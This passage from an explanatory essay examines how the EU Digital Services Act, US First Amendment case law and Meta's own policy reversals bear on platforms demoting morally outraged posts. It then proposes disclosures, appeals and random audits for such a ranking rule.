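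Article 38 requires the same large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's interests. This version doesn't have to be the default or chronological. It could still use an outrage label, because the label describes the post and not the reader.

The rules on explanations leave a gap. Article 17 requires a platform to give the author reasons when it restricts a post's visibility, and expressly includes demotion. Articles 20 and 21 then let the author complain to the platform and go to an outside dispute body. But these duties apply when the platform acts because the post is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform could argue that outrage is one ranking signal among many, that the post has broken no rule, and that the platform therefore owes the author nothing.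 The platform could remove the doubt by writing the penalty into its terms.

Enforcement has begun to reach recommender systems, though not over moral outrage. The first fine under the DSA was €120 million against X on 5 December 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. It concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*. In January 2026, the European Commission announced that it was extending a separate investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

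The European Commission has since made preliminary findings against two other companies. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers Meta's highly personalised recommender systems and features such as infinite scroll. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns a feed that keeps showing people similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Both companies can still respond. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

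The European Commission wants Meta to make its recommender system less engagement-oriented, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA*. Meta could comply by changing how much weight the system gives to replies and time spent, without classifying anyone's speech as moralized.

### Who controls curation in the United States

In the United States, the Constitution mostly leaves the choice to the company. *Moody* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that the First Amendment protects Facebook's and YouTube's choices when they use their own standards to decide which posts appear in their main feeds, or in what order. A state can't override those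 choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

A company that demotes moral outrage under a published standard therefore has a strong claim to protection. A state law that either forbade or required the practice would face the same objection as the Texas law, because the state would be replacing the company's judgement with its own.

The Court didn't rule on rankings that contain no such judgement. In a footnote, Kagan excluded feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "without any regard to independent content standards". Lower courts are now deciding which feeds that exclusion covers. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit mostly rejected an industry group's challenge to the California law, which bars personalised feeds for minors without parental consent. According to Davila's summary of the ruling, feeds range from those that express a platform's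 own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences, and courts have to examine each one.

Davila's own order in August 2026 went further by separating moderation, which he considered expressive, from engagement-based personalisation, which he did not. The companies argued that their engineers made an editorial choice when they decided to maximise engagement, but he held that this kind of human involvement doesn't turn a feed into a message. Oddly, a company's engagement formula may therefore have little protection, while a penalty it adds to posts labelled as outrage because it believes outrage is bad would probably have a lot.

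Critics reject the distinction. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects to protecting the decision to block a post but not the decision to recommend one. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, sees harm to both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. They have a point about ordinary feeds, where standards and predictions together produce a single order. If a post falls from second place to fourth, a reader can't tell which of the two moved it.

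The order is preliminary and concerns only children's feeds. Davila also refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 6 November, when Rijo described the dispute in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026).

The Florida case from *Moody* also continues. In June 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida found in its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) that the governor's statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was based on viewpoint. The judge still declined to rule for either side without a trial. Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that the trial would take place in September.

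### Meta changes its mind

Meta's handling of political posts shows how much a company can change on its own. In 2021 it began reducing political content in Facebook's feed, saying users had asked for less. In February 2024 it said Instagram and Threads would by default stop recommending political posts from accounts users didn't follow, though users could change this in their settings. Meta counted posts about laws, elections and social topics as political.

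On 7 January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would bring this content back and personalise it using signals such as what people liked and viewed. He called the earlier approach "pretty blunt". Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme with outside organisations and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct.

The earlier rule was based on subject matter, so it applied to a calm guide to voting as well as to an attack on voters. Kaplan's criticism was reasonable. But Meta justified both the reduction and the reversal by what users wanted, and users did not vote on either. Someone who campaigned on Instagram, for example, stopped being recommended to strangers in 2024 and could be recommended to them again in 2025.

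Critics linked Meta's reversal to Donald Trump's return to office two weeks later, while the company presented it as a return to free expression. Outsiders can't check the motive, and they had little chance to examine the plan before it took effect. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily. A rule against moral outrage would be just as easy to reverse, so even if it reduced hostility, the benefit would last only as long as the company's leaders chose to keep the rule.

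### Disclosures, appeals and audits

A company that wants people to accept a rule on moralized posts has to let them see and challenge it. Different people need different information.

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| The public | The definition, the reason for the rule, examples from both sides of the line and a dated record of changes |
| Readers | A notice that the rule affects their feed, with a switch beside the feed that stays where they set it |
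| Authors | A message when the rule costs a post much of its audience, with the reason and a way to appeal |
| Outside researchers | Labels, scores and positions for a random sample of posts, with and without the rule |

The last row is the most useful for measuring effects. The platform can rank the same candidate posts with and without the label and record how far each one moves. Adding up these moves across millions of posts would show which causes and groups of authors lose readers.

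Telling authors about every small change would be impractical. In the litigation that led to *Moody*, one appeals court thought a duty to explain millions of decisions a day was too burdensome, while another thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether such duties unduly burden expression, a test that Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* describes as relatively lenient. Limiting notices to posts that lose, say, half their expected views would cover the serious cases and be easier for a platform to defend in court.

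An appeals process has to separate classifier errors from objections to the rule. When the classifier has misread a post, a reviewer can correct the label and restore the post's score, and should do so within hours because restoring it has little effect once the news is old. If the post's author accepts the label but thinks posts expressing anger at police abuse should keep their reach, a reviewer can't settle the dispute. Complaints like this should go to whoever can change the rule, and the company should publish how many it receives and what they are about.

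Even a good appeals system will miss most mistakes. Suppose a platform demotes a million posts a day, half of them wrongly, and 1% of the authors appeal. Reviewing those 10,000 appeals at 40 an hour would take 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people working full time. Even if every appeal were justified and succeeded, the platform would correct only 2% of its 500,000 mistakes. The authors who appeal are also likely to be the ones with the most time and confidence, so the corrections would favour them.

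The system therefore also needs audits of randomly chosen posts, including those whose authors never complained. The audits should check the classifier and also test the rule itself, by comparing the reach of complaints about some conduct with the reach of posts defending it. Article 37 of the DSA already requires large platforms in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Vetted researchers can also request non-public data to study systemic risks, under rules that came into force on 29 October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

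Publishing a rule makes it easier to evade, so a platform may have reason to withhold exact weights and test posts from the public, but it has no good reason to withhold them from auditors.

Finally, the company should announce changes before they take effect, except in an emergency, and give each rule an expiry date. To renew a rule, it would have to publish how hostility, readers' knowledge and the reach of true complaints changed while the rule was in force, and ask the affected groups again whether they accept it.
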